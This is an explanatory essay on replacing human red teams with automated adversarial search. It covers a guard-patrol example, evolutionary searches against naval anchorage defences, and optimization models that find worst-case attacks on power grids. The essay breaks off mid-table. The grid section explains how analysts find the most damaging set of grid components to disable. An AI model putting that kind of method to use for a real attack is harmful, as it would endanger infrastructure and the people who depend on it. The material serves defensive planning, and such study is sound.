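# Automated adversarial search as a substitute for human red teaming of plans and designs

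## What a human red team does and what a search replaces

A red team is a group of people who attack or challenge a plan or design on its owner's behalf, so that the owner learns of its flaws before an enemy or an accident exposes them. The name comes from American war games of the Cold War. According to *Moving Forward with Computational Red Teaming* (Wheeler, 2012), a report for Australia's defence science agency, the blue team in those games stood for the United States and the red team for the Soviet Union. Today the side whose plan is being tested is called Blue, and the attacker is called Red.

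For decades, engineers and military analysts have used software to do parts of a red team's work. In automated adversarial search, the software tries many attacker moves against a model of the plan and keeps those that do the most damage. How much of a red team's work it can take over depends on what that work consists of, and the people who write doctrine do not entirely agree on that.

### Three jobs under one name

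The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) defines a red team by its purpose, the "rigorous analysis and challenge" of an organisation's plans, programmes, ideas and assumptions. Wheeler defines red teaming as critical analysis by an independent party, through challenge and contest of argument, to improve decisions. Neither definition mentions an enemy. Wheeler left the enemy out on purpose, because Red may stand for a wildfire, a disease or arctic frost, and the essential part is that somebody challenges the plan. In computer security, the emphasis is mostly on adversaries. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) treats emulating them as the defining feature of red teaming.

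Much of this disagreement goes away once we separate the three jobs red teams do: playing an opponent, probing a built system and challenging assumptions. In *Red Team*, a review of a book by the policy analyst Micah Zenko, Cancian (2017) quotes Zenko's matching list of methods: simulations, vulnerability probes and alternative analysis. Cancian warns that this list is broader than the usual military meaning of red teaming.

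The Ministry of Defence has a separate name, "red cell", for a group that plays the opponent. A red cell writes the adversary's plans, forecasts its reactions to Blue, and plays its side in wargames. Members need expert knowledge of the adversary and should work apart from Blue's planners so that they have no inside knowledge of Blue's intentions. The usual mistake is mirroring, the assumption that the adversary thinks as Blue does. The Ministry's example is Pearl Harbor. American officials knew that Japan's leaders thought an attack risky and doubted that they could win a long war, so the officials inferred that Japan would not attack. But Japan's leaders expected the United States to negotiate quickly instead of fighting on. A simulated Japan that used the American estimate to weigh its options would not have attacked, however many options a computer generated for it.

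A red team can challenge a plan's assumptions through desk work. In the Ministry's "assumptions review", the team marks every assumption in the plan, including those obscured by words such as "typically" and "generally". It asks what evidence supports each one and when it might fail, then rates it as supported, caveated or unsupported. In a "pre-mortem", the team supposes that the plan has failed spectacularly and works backwards step by step from the immediate cause to a decision that the planner controls.

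A team that probes a built system tries to break into a real building or computer network, so it can see directly whether an attack works. This kind of red teaming overlaps with playing an opponent. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a review for the Pentagon, puts attacks on computer systems under "surrogate adversaries", alongside the opposing forces in training exercises.

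The Ministry recommends a team of about six people, and it admits that formal teams are slow to set up and need a lot of resources. Its answer in 2021 was to teach ordinary staff quick red-team habits. Automation is another way to address the shortage of people and time.

### Attacking something that does not exist yet

Wheeler points out that red teams can test proposed systems as well as existing ones. The organisers of *Red Teaming and Network Security*, a panel at the NDSS Symposium on computer security, argued that a red team's feedback helps most during development, when designers can still make changes easily. The Defense Science Board found that organisations too often call in a red team only after major problems have arisen. But it also warned that a heavy-handed attack on a promising idea at a very early stage can kill it.

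Before anyone has walked a patrol, a human red team or a search program can attack it only through a description, such as a map, a set of orders, a drawing or a computer simulation. The program has only what somebody wrote into it, while people also know things the description leaves out, for example that guards get bored and that some of them have debts.

Owners restrict human teams too, so the contrast with automated search is easy to overstate. Analysts at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describe a bank that hires a red team to test its vault. If the bank worries most about cat burglars, it may equip the team with lockpicks and rope. If the team fails to break in, the bank knows the vault withstood those tools but has learned little about whether someone could talk their way past the front desk.

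### The five parts of a search

An automated search needs a model of the plan, a set of moves to try, an objective, a search method and a person to review what it finds.

A warehouse has three doors, A, B and C. One guard patrols them on a published timetable, reaching door A at 22:00 and every fifteen minutes after that, door B five minutes later, and door C five minutes after B. At 02:30 the guard takes a break and skips one round. An intruder needs twenty minutes alone at a door to force the lock. Staff arrive at every door at 06:00.

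The *model of the plan* is the simulation, set of equations or formal description that the search runs on instead of the real thing. Here it consists of the timetable, the twenty-minute figure and a note of what is behind each door: stock worth £5,000 behind A, stock worth £2,000 behind B, and the electrical switchroom behind C, which contains nothing a thief would take.

The *move set* is everything the simulated attacker is allowed to do. This intruder may choose one of three doors and any of the 480 minutes from 22:00 to 05:59 to arrive, which makes 1,440 possible attacks.

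The *objective* is the number that the simulated attacker tries to raise or lower, here the value of the goods stolen. An intruder who arrives at door *d* at minute *t* scores the value of the stock behind *d* if neither the guard nor the staff reach that door between *t* and *t* + 20, and scores zero otherwise.

The *search method* determines which moves the program tries and in what order. With only 1,440 attacks, the program can try them all. Most real move sets are far too large for that, so the program must sample them or build new attempts from its better earlier ones.

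The guard normally returns to each door after fifteen minutes, which is too soon for a twenty-minute job. The break leaves each door in turn unchecked for thirty minutes.

| Door | Visits either side of the break | Arrivals that get in | Score for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 02:15 and 02:45 | 02:16 to 02:24 | 5,000 |
| B | 02:20 and 02:50 | 02:21 to 02:29 | 2,000 |
| C | 02:25 and 02:55 | 02:26 to 02:34 | 0 |

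The program therefore reports eighteen attacks that score above zero, nine at door A and nine at door B, and all of them exploit the break.

*Human review* comes next. Somebody has to check that the guard really skips that round and that twenty minutes is about right for those locks, then choose a remedy, perhaps a relief guard. Working tools have the same parts. In *Analysis of Key Installation Protection using Computerized Red Teaming*, Ranjeet, Hingston and colleagues (2011) combined a scenario file, a list of behaviour settings the program could vary, a scoring formula and a search algorithm, and left an expert to check whether the promising results were legitimate.

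Automating the search makes its findings harder to review. *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, a trade-press article from Help Net Security, describes software that lets one operator run hundreds of attacks in an afternoon. The scarce skill then becomes triage, or deciding which findings reflect a real risk. Faster discovery also doesn't help if nobody acts on the findings. Cancian recalls that a red team at the US Federal Aviation Administration warned of critical security shortcomings before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that the agency's leaders did not act.

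### How real flaws escape and false ones appear

The table already contains one escaped flaw. Nine arrivals at door C get the intruder into the switchroom, where a saboteur could cut the power to the whole site. The program tried all nine, and they all worked in the model. Because the objective counts theft but not sabotage, each scored zero and was grouped with the failures. This is a *misjudged result*: the search tried the attack, but its objective or automatic judge scored it wrongly. An owner who reads the report and puts alarms on doors A and B leaves door C as weak as before. Running the program for longer would not help, because the fault is in the scoring.

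Suppose instead that the programmer, to save time, lets the intruder arrive only on the hour. That leaves 24 attacks, and in each the guard turns up within ten minutes. The search finds no successful attack, which is called a *null result*. The model still contains the 27 successful attacks, but they all have arrival times between 02:16 and 02:34, and the program tried nothing between 02:00 and 03:00. A flaw that is in the model but that the search missed is an *unreached flaw*. More searching does help here, and how much a null result should reassure us is partly a statistical question.

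Suppose the guard takes a bribe to leave door A unlocked. The program can only choose a door and a minute, so it would miss the bribe even if it tried every second of the night, 86,400 attacks in all. This is a *flaw outside the model*, a real flaw that no permitted move can reach. If the owner added bribery to the move set, the program would find it at once, but somebody has to think of bribery first, and that is still the job of the assumptions review.

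Upton, Johnson and McDonald found in *Breaking Blue* (2004) that their program had little flexibility in the attacks it could generate, because it varied only the numerical settings of its simulated attackers. They proposed letting it change the attackers' structure as well. This would widen the range of possible attacks, but people would still decide what the simulated world contains.

A search can also produce a *false find*, an attack that works in the model but would fail in reality. Suppose the programmer adds a floor plan so that the intruder can move about, but forgets to mark one wall of the stockroom as solid. The program soon reports an intruder who walks through the wall and takes the £5,000 at any minute of the night. Searches tend to produce false finds because they keep whatever scores highest, and a modelling mistake that favours Red scores very high. False finds waste effort,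 and also money if the owner pays to guard the wall. But a reviewer can check this one by going to look at the wall. The bribed guard and the open switchroom are not on the list of finds, so nothing prompts anyone to check for them.

### The names, and two claims about replacement

Ranjeet and colleagues credit Upton and McDonald with first suggesting, in 2003, that an evolutionary algorithm, which breeds better attacks from earlier ones, could do red teaming inside a simulation. By 2004 Upton, Johnson and McDonald, all at the MITRE Corporation in the United States, were calling the idea "AutoRedTeaming" and had run a first test on the defence of a fixed structure. Wheeler dates the field later, tracing "computational red teaming" to *Characterizing warfare in red teaming* (Yang, Abbass and Sarker, 2006) and noting that Choo and colleagues took up "automated red teaming" in 2007. The MITRE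 papers show that the practice began before 2006, so that year can at most be the origin of a phrase. The meaning of "automated red teaming" has since changed. In *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026), it mostly means software that sends hostile inputs to an AI system and measures the share that draw a forbidden response.

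The originators proposed that a search take over only part of the human team's work. Upton and colleagues called their method complementary to manual red teaming and wanted its output to "enhance or assist the manual effort". Wheeler's definition of computational red teaming also includes support for red teams. The argument for using a search this way is mostly about scale. Wheeler observes that a program can examine far more situations than people could in the same time and can record every run for replay. Srivastava and colleagues add lower cost and greater consistency, and they too favour a hybrid in which people keep strategic oversight.

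The strong claim is that a search can replace the team. Skroch (2009), in *Modeling and simulation of Red Teaming*, a position paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, raised the possibility that simulation might "augment or replace traditional red teams in some situations". *Computational Red Teaming* (Abbass, Bender and colleagues, 2011) offers a definition, reprinted by Wheeler, that allows a computer either to assist a human exercise or to carry out "the whole activity in silico". Neither paper claims that software can replace every red team, so the dispute is over the situations in which it can replace one.

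Skroch argued by analogy with chess. Programs since IBM's Deep Blue have beaten people at a contest between two sides, so they should be able to beat red teams too. But the rules of chess describe the game completely. They define every legal move and what counts as checkmate, so the model omits no winning moves and includes none that are impossible on the board. A program can miss a winning move only by failing to reach it in the search, and faster search finds more of those moves. Deep Blue's record is therefore good evidence about search methods but provides very little evidence about the model, the move set or the objective, which somebody has to invent for a warehouse or a war plan. Wheeler grants that a computer is "entirely objective, within the scope of its original programming", and that the people who design, run and interpret the exercise still set its limits.

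The two claims also need different evidence. To support the weaker claim, it is enough to show that a search finds real flaws with less effort than people would need. The stronger claim needs a comparison in which capable people attack the same plan, are free to go beyond the model, and find nothing important that the search missed.

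## Evolutionary search against a naval patrol plan

The warehouse program could try all 1,440 of its attacks. An attacker facing a naval patrol plan has far more choices, because several boats can each start from many places, follow many routes and react in different ways when they meet a patrol. In one well-documented study of an anchorage, the attacker, Red, had about 10²⁸ possible plans. No computer can try them all, so analysts use searches that build new attacks from the more successful earlier ones.

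### How a program breeds attacks

The program first needs a way to predict what a given attack would do. Most of this work uses agent-based simulation. The programmer writes rules for each boat, soldier or vehicle (an "agent") rather than an equation for the whole battle, and the computer plays out the agents' encounters on a map in time steps. At each step, every agent checks what it can detect, moves according to its rules, and shoots if an enemy is in range.

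Many of these studies use MANA, a simulation from New Zealand's Defence Technology Agency. An agent's "personality" in MANA is mostly a list of weights from −100 to 100 that set how strongly things repel or attract it. A few numbers can describe a patrol boat. In Ranjeet and colleagues' study, the Blue boats follow a set route at speed 60 until a Red boat comes within sensor range. The weight for "enemy" then jumps from 0 to 100 and the speed rises to 80, so the boat gives chase.

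Such models leave out wind, gravity and the detailed physics of weapons. Decraene, Chandramohan and colleagues (2010) defend this in *Evolvable Simulations Applied to Automated Red Teaming*, arguing that local interactions between agents are enough to produce the patterns typical of real battlefields. They do not test this claim against real vessels.

Shots hit or miss at random, so the same plan can succeed in one run and fail in the next. The program therefore runs each plan many times and averages the results. If a plan's true success rate is *p*, the average of *n* runs will typically be off by about √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*). For a plan that succeeds half the time, the typical error after 30 runs is about nine percentage points.

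An evolutionary search wraps a loop around the simulation:

1. The program writes a first population of Red plans at random. Each plan is a string of numbers, such as starting points, waypoints and personality weights.
2. It runs every plan many times against the same Blue plan.
3. It averages the results to give each plan a score on the objective.
4. It selects parents for the next population, favouring plans with better scores.
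5. It makes new plans from the parents. Recombination mixes the numbers of two parents, and mutation changes some numbers at random.
6. It returns to step 2 with the new population and stops after a fixed number of rounds, or generations.

The first test at the MITRE Corporation, which Upton and colleagues described in 2004, was a simple version of this loop. It set simulated attackers against the defence of a fixed structure. Each of 25 generations had 80 candidate plans, and each plan was run 50 times, for a total of 100,000 simulated attacks. The program used mutation without recombination and chose parents by tournament, in which a few candidates compete and the best is selected. The settings for Blue, the defender, stayed fixed and could represent anything a defender controls, such as the number of guards or the layout of sensors.

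Their short paper gives the size of the search but not which attacks broke Blue, so it is evidence that the procedure was practical in 2004 but very little evidence that it was useful. The MITRE team saw the search as a first step, to be followed by more detailed simulations, wargames and "threat drills".

### Seven patrol vessels and ten anchored ships

Decraene and colleagues studied an anchorage on a map of 100 by 50 nautical miles. Ten merchant ships are anchored at random positions within an area of 30 by 10 nautical miles. Seven Blue vessels protect them, with four small, fast boats patrolling outside the anchorage and three larger, heavily armoured ships inside it. Five Red boats attack, three from the north and two from the south. Blue can see three times as far as Red, and it takes two hits to sink a Blue vessel but only one to sink a Red boat.

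A Red plan consists of routes and personality weights. Each route has a starting point, one to five intermediate waypoints, and a finishing point on the opposite side of the map, so the boats must try to escape. The weights set how aggressive the boats are towards Blue, how strongly they tend to move as a group, and how determined they are to keep to the route.

Red tries to sink as many merchant ships as possible while losing as few of its own boats as possible. These two objectives conflict because Red's boats have to come within range of Blue's guns to attack.

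One way to handle the conflict is to fix an exchange rate between success and lost boats. Ranjeet and colleagues did this in a related scenario, where two to five unarmed Red boats try to slip past three patrol boats and reach the coast. Their score was *pN*² − *L* + *N*, where *p* is the share of runs in which Red succeeds, *N* is the number of Red boats and *L* is the average number lost. With five boats, certain success adds 25 points and each lost boat subtracts one, so sacrificing a boat lowers the score only slightly. With two boats, certain success adds only four points. The program found decoy tactics once Red had three boats, with one distracting the patrols while the other two went through. Somebody has to choose the exchange rate before seeing any results, and a different rate might have produced different tactics.

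Decraene and colleagues avoided that choice by looking for a Pareto front. One plan *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both objectives and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of plans that no other plan dominates. Two of the plans that they reported show the trade-off:

| Red plan | Red boats lost, of 5 | Merchant ships sunk, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One intermediate waypoint | 1.0 | 4.93 |
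| Two intermediate waypoints | 3.1 | 7.97 |

Neither plan dominates the other, because the second sinks about three more ships but loses about two more boats. The search would discard a plan that lost 3.1 boats and sank only four ships, because the first plan is better on both counts. An attacker who wants the boats back would prefer the first plan, and one who does not expect to return would prefer the second. Blue's planners can prepare for both plans without guessing which kind of attacker will come.

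In the first plan, three of the five Red boats stay out of the anchorage. The other two go in to fight, and Blue usually sinks one of them. In the second plan, Blue usually sinks three boats before they complete their routes, so the extra waypoint helps Red little.

To find the front, the researchers used NSGA-II, the second version of the Non-dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm. It sorts each population into layers: the first holds the plans that no other plan dominates, the second holds those that only first-layer plans dominate, and so on. The algorithm fills the next generation from the top layer down. When only part of a layer fits, it takes plans from the least crowded parts of that layer first, which keeps a range of attacks from cautious to reckless.

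Each search tested 100 plans per generation for 200 generations, or 20,000 plans in total. It simulated each plan 30 times, for 600,000 simulated attacks. The researchers repeated the search six times.

### The simulation that stopped too soon

Xu, Low and Choo had already studied the same anchorage in 2009. They counted only the merchant ships sunk and ignored Red's losses. They increased the number of waypoints by hand from one experiment to the next, and found that Red's attacks were most effective on routes with three waypoints. This seems to show that an attacker needs a few turns to get round the patrols and that further turns add nothing.

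Decraene and colleagues ran further experiments to find out why three waypoints worked best. They found that the simulation stopped after 250 time steps, before the Red boats could reach a fourth waypoint, so a route with five waypoints was in practice a route with three. The search could not reward anything the boats might have achieved later. They wrote that the time limit was "potentially set too low" and may have kept better routes from evolving.

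Any attack that needed 300 time steps was therefore a flaw outside the 2009 search's model, and neither a faster computer nor a thousand more generations would have found it. The problem was not obvious from the results, because a three-waypoint attack is plausible, and people found it only by asking why the answer was three waypoints.

The researchers then raised the limit from 250 steps to 2,000. They expected more elaborate attacks, perhaps with some boats luring the patrols away while others covered the anchorage, but the attacks were simple. Of the 139 best plans from the six searches, 137 used one intermediate waypoint and the rest used two. Progress had levelled off in all six searches, which suggests that longer runs would have added little.

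The evidence does not quite show that the old time limit produced a wrong answer and the longer simulation corrected it. Routes with one waypoint and routes with three both fitted into the old limit, so raising it does not obviously explain why the shorter ones now did better. The researchers had also changed the objectives to count Red's losses, and an extra leg can keep a boat within Blue's reach for longer. They also let the search choose the number of waypoints, which Xu, Low and Choo had set by hand. Repeating the 2009 experiment with only the time limit changed would show whether the limit alone explains the difference.

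Decraene and colleagues' own explanation is that the anchorage is fairly small and Red has five boats, so each boat can cover one part of it by a simple route.

A year later, Zeng, Decraene and colleagues (2011) returned to the anchorage in *High-dimensional Objective-based Data Farming*. They started with the same 250-step limit and again had to raise it, this time to 1,200, to allow for longer routes.

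### A larger anchorage and a single attacker

To test the geographical explanation, Decraene and colleagues made the anchorage much larger and doubled the number of merchant ships to 20. They made the Blue patrols faster and their paths longer to match, and left Red with one boat. A lone boat cannot split the area with others, so it should need a longer route.

The results matched the prediction. Of the 46 best plans, only three used one intermediate waypoint, while 21 used two, 12 used three and ten used five. One of the two-waypoint plans sank 9.63 ships on average, and the Red boat survived in 20% of runs. A five-waypoint plan sank slightly fewer ships, 9.27 on average, but the boat survived in 80% of runs. On this longer route, the boat entered the anchorage through gaps between the patrols, attacked, and left without fighting any Blue vessel.

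A finding like this is useful to a plan's owner because it identifies a route and a gap that a planner can check on a chart. It is weaker as evidence about real patrols. Blue's vessels start every run from the same positions, so over 600,000 runs the search can fit its attack to their timing more closely than someone watching from the shore could. A patrol that varied its timing might defeat the attack without another boat. The gaps may also come from how the researchers stretched the original patrol to suit a bigger anchorage. They did that to see whether long routes would appear, and nobody had proposed the stretched patrol as a real plan.

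An 80% survival rate over 30 runs (24 survivals) has a typical error of about seven percentage points. Picking the best averages out of 20,000 also tends to favor lucky plans. Running the winning plans again with fresh random numbers would show how much of their advantage was luck.

The choice of which settings the search may vary matters even more. Zeng and colleagues observed that experts typically choose fewer than ten, although even a simple MANA model can contain over a thousand. The experts choose by experience and intuition, so the search may only confirm what they already suspected. Zeng and colleagues instead let the search vary 60 of Red's settings in one experiment and 80 in another. This raised the number of possible plans to about 10¹³⁴ and 10¹⁸⁷, of which each search could evaluate only 10,000.

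This wider choice of settings leaves fewer flaws outside the model, but the search is likely to miss more of the flaws inside it. All 80 settings still describe how five armed boats move and react, so none of them lets an attacker come in aboard a supply vessel that has permission to enter.

### Comparisons with people and with first drafts

DSO National Laboratories, Singapore's defence research organisation, built the Automated Red Teaming (ART) software that inspired the tool used in the anchorage study. *Automated Red Teaming* (Chua, Sim and colleagues, 2008) presented ART as a complement to manual red teaming and compared the two. Later papers summarise the Singaporean comparisons only briefly and give no scores.

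Two of the studies took place at international workshops on military simulation. Chung, Seng and colleagues (2007) studied the protection of coastal installations in *Team 7*, and Han, Chung and colleagues (2009) studied the anchorage in *Team 1*. According to Zeng and colleagues, the coastal study pitted three Blue ships against five Red ones, and ART produced tactics that the researchers had found unintuitive when they did the red teaming by hand. The anchorage study reached a similar conclusion. Ranjeet and colleagues report a stronger claim without endorsing it, writing that ART "is claimed" to discover tactics superior to those of manual red teaming.

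This is weak evidence even that ART beat people. The human attackers in the coastal study seem to have been the researchers themselves, who knew the model well but were not an independent red team. Surprise is also a poor measure of quality, because a tactic can be unintuitive because it exploits a mistake in the simulation. Judging whether ART could replace a red team would also require a list of the attacks that people found and ART missed, which the summaries don't include. They do support the modest claim that the software produced ideas its users had not had.

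ART's best-known figure comes from *Automated red teaming* (Choo, Chua and Tay, 2007), which reported that changing only the behaviour of a Red force defending an urban area improved its survivability by 27%. The search varied eight settings, such as squad aggressiveness and cohesion. The 27% is measured against the behaviour that analysts first gave Red, so it shows how far the search improved on a first draft. A capable human team revising the same draft might have improved it by less, as much or more.

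Lee and Ang (2006) describe a similar experiment more fully in *Team 7*. A Blue company had to clear a route through a built-up area against an ambush, and ART varied 21 settings for Red's tanks and infantry fighting vehicles. Lee and Ang tested three mixes of Blue vehicles. Non-line-of-sight (NLOS) weapons can hit targets that the firing vehicle cannot see.

| Blue company | Blue losses, first draft | Blue losses, after search | Red losses, first draft | Red losses, after search |
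|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank-heavy | 28.6% | 35.5% | 66.9% | 53.2% |
| Balanced | 52.0% | 65.2% | 70.6% | 58.9% |
| NLOS-heavy | 62.9% | 86.1% | 65.0% | 50.0% |

Red did better on both measures in every case, but some of what the search found is trivial. The best ambushing vehicles had stealth settings between 92 and 97 on a scale that stopped at 99. Lee and Ang don't describe any drawback to raising Red's stealth, and a search will naturally push a setting towards its limit when raising it only helps. The software that Decraene and colleagues later built can address this problem by letting the user link settings so that improving one worsens another, but they did not use this option in the anchorage experiments.

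Lee and Ang's advice to Blue also shows how much depends on the people who interpret the results. They suggested a show of force, "shock and awe", to make Red less aggressive. But Red's most effective reinforcement tanks against the tank-heavy and balanced companies already had negative settings for individual aggression, about −80 and −77. Frightening those crews might push them towards the behaviour that worked best for Red.

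### Letting Blue adapt

In all these experiments, Blue sticks to its plan even when the plan is going badly. The search produces a list of successful attacks, and analysts must work out the repairs by hand. In coevolution, the program searches on behalf of both sides, so each adapts to the other.

McDonald and Upton (2005), in *Investigating the Dynamics of Competition*, evolved the plans of two opposing sides in turns, using a land scenario from a study for the US Marine Corps. One side evolved for 30 generations to find its best reply to the other side's strongest current plan, and then the other side did the same. Each side had 30 candidate plans and could vary four settings, such as the size of its groups and whether to pursue or avoid the enemy.

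After six turns each, the best scores had hardly changed. McDonald and Upton thought that both sides might have found robust plans early on, or that the eight settings might have had little influence on who won. The first explanation would reassure Blue's commander, but the second would mean that the experiment was too narrow to reveal much. The scores alone are not enough to tell which is right. They suggested varying more settings next time.

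Blue and Red affected each other's results in Automated Co-Evolution, a Singaporean system. *Team 1* (Lauren, Silwood and colleagues, 2009) applied it to a scenario in which a Blue frigate protected a lightly armed troop vessel from seven fast Red boats, four carrying rocket-propelled grenades and three acting as suicide bombers. More than 30 neutral ships were nearby, and Blue could not judge an approaching boat's intent until it came within 500 metres. Any damage to the troop vessel counted as a Red success.

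The researchers ran five rounds. In each, Blue adapted and then Red replied. They repeated the experiment with the attackers split between north and south. The figures below are the troop vessel's average losses, as percentages.

| Round | One direction, after Blue adapts | One direction, after Red replies | Two directions, after Blue adapts | Two directions, after Red replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
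| 1 | 0 | 95 | 10 | 90 |
| 2 | 0 | 85 | 35 | 100 |
| 3 | 0 | 35 | 5 | 100 |
| 4 | 0 | 35 | 10 | 100 |
| 5 | 0 | 40 | 20 | 100 |

A one-sided search that stopped after Red's first reply would have reported a 95% success rate for Red and made the escort look hopeless. By the third round, Blue had found a better defence, in which the troop vessel fled and the frigate followed. This separated the attackers, so the frigate could deal with them one at a time. Red's best response was to send all its boats in at once, which worked in well under half the runs.

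Splitting the attackers undid that progress. The larger northern group drew the frigate towards it, and the remaining boats attacked the unguarded troop vessel. The researchers had chosen by hand to let Red start from both sides, and that choice therefore mattered more than several rounds of adaptation.

Blue's failure to find an answer also needs careful interpretation, because its search could vary only how far its scout boats spread out, how aggressively the frigate went for the attackers, and how closely the frigate stayed with the troop vessel. It could not add a second escort. In a third version, Lauren and colleagues removed the frigate's main gun and rapid-fire defensive gun, and the troop vessel's losses were at least 80% even after Blue adapted. They warned that the scenario was abstract and that the normal frigate's weapons were probably too effective against small boats.

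The experiment with attackers from one direction took about 28,000 simulations and 20 hours on a computing cluster. This allowed only 20 repetitions of each plan, so the difference between 35% and 40% in the last two rounds is not meaningful. Coevolution takes more computation because every change by one side makes the other side's earlier search out of date. Decraene and colleagues also warn that a plan that holds up against many enemy tactics may be only average against each.

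A plan's owner also needs to know more than whether the plan won the latest round. Hingston and Preuss (2011) argued in *Red teaming with coevolution* that red teaming needs specially designed algorithms. Their algorithm evolves strong strategies together with the most dangerous counter-strategies, so the owner gets a plan and a warning about what could defeat it.

### From red teaming to design

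The MITRE line of work continued for more than a decade. In 2017, two of its founders and their colleagues at the US Naval Postgraduate School and the Marine Corps published a new tool, ARTeMIS (Automated Red Teaming Multiobjective Innovation Seeker). *Invoking “ARTeMIS”* (Upton, McDonald and colleagues, 2017) describes an evolutionary search that adjusts the size of its own mutations as it runs and looks for a varied set of plans that hold up when conditions change.

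Upton, McDonald and colleagues tested ARTeMIS by using it to improve Blue's plan rather than to search for Red attacks. A Blue convoy had to pass through a strait threatened by mobile Red missile launchers, and the program varied Blue's use of drones: how many flew, how fast, with what sensors, and how quickly Blue acted on a sighting. The two objectives were cost and a measure based on the number of Red launcher teams captured. After 200 iterations, the Pareto front held 26 options for a commander to choose from. The same search method can find weaknesses in a plan or help write one, and the researchers say ARTeMIS suits any problem, with or without a Red side.

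Other researchers have worked on changing the structure of simulated attackers as well as their numerical settings, as the MITRE team had wanted to do. In *Evolving behaviour trees for automated discovery of novel combat strategy*, Masek, Lam and colleagues evolve branching sets of rules that determine what units in a wargame do in different circumstances.

ART and ARTeMIS are hard to trace in public work from 2025 or 2026, but researchers still study the naval problem. In 2025 the Defense AI Observatory, a group at Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg, published a study of AI tactics for a frigate escorting a tanker past fast attack craft, almost the same scenario Lauren and colleagues used 16 years earlier. The study concluded that AI-based coordination has military value beyond adding firepower. Livsey (2025) reviewed the study and thought this conclusion worth taking seriously, but suspected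 that the results were more equivocal than the research team believed.

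## Optimization against a power grid's defence plan

Decraene and colleagues could not prove that the best attacks their search found on the anchorage were the best possible. For a power grid, a program can often prove a limit on the damage any attack could do, because fairly simple equations predict where electricity flows after a line fails.

Engineers already test grids for N−1 security, the ability to meet all demand after any single component fails. This test suits accidents better than sabotage, because a saboteur can pick several components whose combined loss does far more damage than their separate losses would. *Analysis of Electric Grid Security Under Terrorist Threat* (Salmeron, Wood and Baldick, 2004) describes a program that looks for the most damaging combination of components a group with limited resources could attack.

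### Three decisions in order

Their program uses an *attacker-defender model*. Red chooses which components to disable, and the grid's operator then reroutes power to keep the loss as small as possible. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, put another decision in front of these two. In a *defender-attacker-defender model*, Blue first chooses which components to protect, or "harden". The whole problem is:

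min over *w* in *W* of [ max over *x* in *X*(*w*) of [ min over *y* in *Y*(*x*) of *cy* ] ]

- *w* is the defence plan. Its entry *w*ₖ is 1 if Blue hardens component *k* and 0 if not. *W* is the set of plans that Blue can afford.
- *x* is the attack plan. Its entry *x*ₖ is 1 if Red attacks component *k* and 0 if not. *X*(*w*) is the set of attacks that Red can afford once Blue has hardened the components in *w*.
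- *y* is the operator's response: the output of each generator, the flow on each line and the demand that goes unserved in each place. *Y*(*x*) is the set of responses that remain physically possible after attack *x*.
- *c* lists the cost of one unit of each activity, so *cy* is the total cost. Unserved demand carries a much higher cost than generation, so *cy* mostly measures the load that customers lose.

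The inner minimum is the least harm the operator can achieve after a given attack. The maximum is the value of that harm under the worst attack, and the outer minimum is the lowest that this worst-case harm can be made by choosing the best defence.

Most of these studies describe the grid with the "DC" power-flow model, which, despite its name, approximates an alternating-current grid. The flow on each line is proportional to the difference in voltage angle between its two ends. Power in must equal power out at every junction, or "bus", and no line may carry more than its capacity. These rules are all linear, and the proofs depend on that.

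### A town, a village and three lines

Suppose a power station supplies a town that needs 60 MW and a village that needs 10 MW. Lines P and Q run to the town by separate routes, and each can carry the full 60 MW. Only line V feeds the village. The table gives the load lost, in megawatts, for each attack and each choice of line to harden.

| Lines attacked | Nothing hardened | P hardened | V hardened |
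|---|---|---|---|
| V | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| P or Q | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| V and one of the town's lines | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| P and Q | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| **Worst with one cut** | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| **Worst with two cuts** | 60 | 10 | 60 |

Red's best target is line V if it can cut only one line, but lines P and Q if it can cut two. A planner who ranked the lines by the harm from cutting each one alone would put V first and give P and Q a score of zero. Hardening V would leave the two-cut worst case at 60 MW, whereas hardening P or Q would lower it to 10 MW. But V is the right line to harden if Red can make only one cut, so no single ranking works for both budgets.

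### Proving that no attack is worse

A computer can check every set of three lines that an attacker could choose. But the test grid that Brown and colleagues used has 69 lines, so there are more than 860,000 ways to choose four lines to attack and more than eight billion ways to choose eight to harden. Programs must therefore rule out most plans without testing them.

Salmeron, Wood and Baldick (2009), in *Worst-Case Interdiction Analysis of Large-Scale Electric Power Grids*, did this for the attacker's problem by decomposition, which splits it into two easier problems and alternates between them:

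1. The program takes one attack, at first an empty one, and solves the operator's problem for it. The largest loss found so far is the *lower bound*, because the worst case must be at least that bad.
2. It notes how much power each working component is carrying and uses these figures to put a ceiling on the damage from every other attack. Removing a line that carries 30 MW should cost customers at most another 30 MW.
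3. It finds the attack with the highest ceiling, counting only the lowest ceiling that any round has given each attack. This figure is the *upper bound*, because no permitted attack can do more damage.
4. It tests that attack in step 1, and repeats the cycle until the two bounds are close enough.

In the invented grid, P and Q normally carry 30 MW each and V carries 10 MW. With two cuts allowed, attacking P and Q can cause a loss of at most 60 MW, and attacking V and P at most 40 MW. The program tests P and Q, finds a loss of exactly 60 MW and stops. Because that loss is more than 40 MW, V and P cannot be the worst pair, and the program doesn't need to test them.

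The difference between the bounds is the *optimality gap*. If the best attack found cuts off 1,000 MW and the upper bound is 1,100 MW, the gap is 100 MW, or 10% of what that attack cuts off. The program may have missed a worse attack, but not one that cuts off more than 1,100 MW. An evolutionary search gives only the lower bound. Its progress may level off, as it did in all six anchorage searches, but that doesn't show how much worse an undiscovered attack could be.

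Salmeron, Wood and Baldick (2004), in *Optimizing Electric Grid Design Under Asymmetric Threat (II)*, measured what a search without an upper bound can miss. They compared their original program, a heuristic that tried a series of promising attacks and kept the best, with an exact method that merges Red's and the operator's decisions into a single problem for standard optimization software. The attack budget is the number of people available to Red. Attacking an overhead line takes one person, a transformer takes two, and a bus or substation takes three.

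| Test grid | Attack budget | Load lost, heuristic (MW) | Load lost, exact method (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 buses | 6 | 1,373 | 1,373 |
| 48 buses | 12 | 2,516 | 2,781 |
| 48 buses | 24 | 3,266 | 4,142 |

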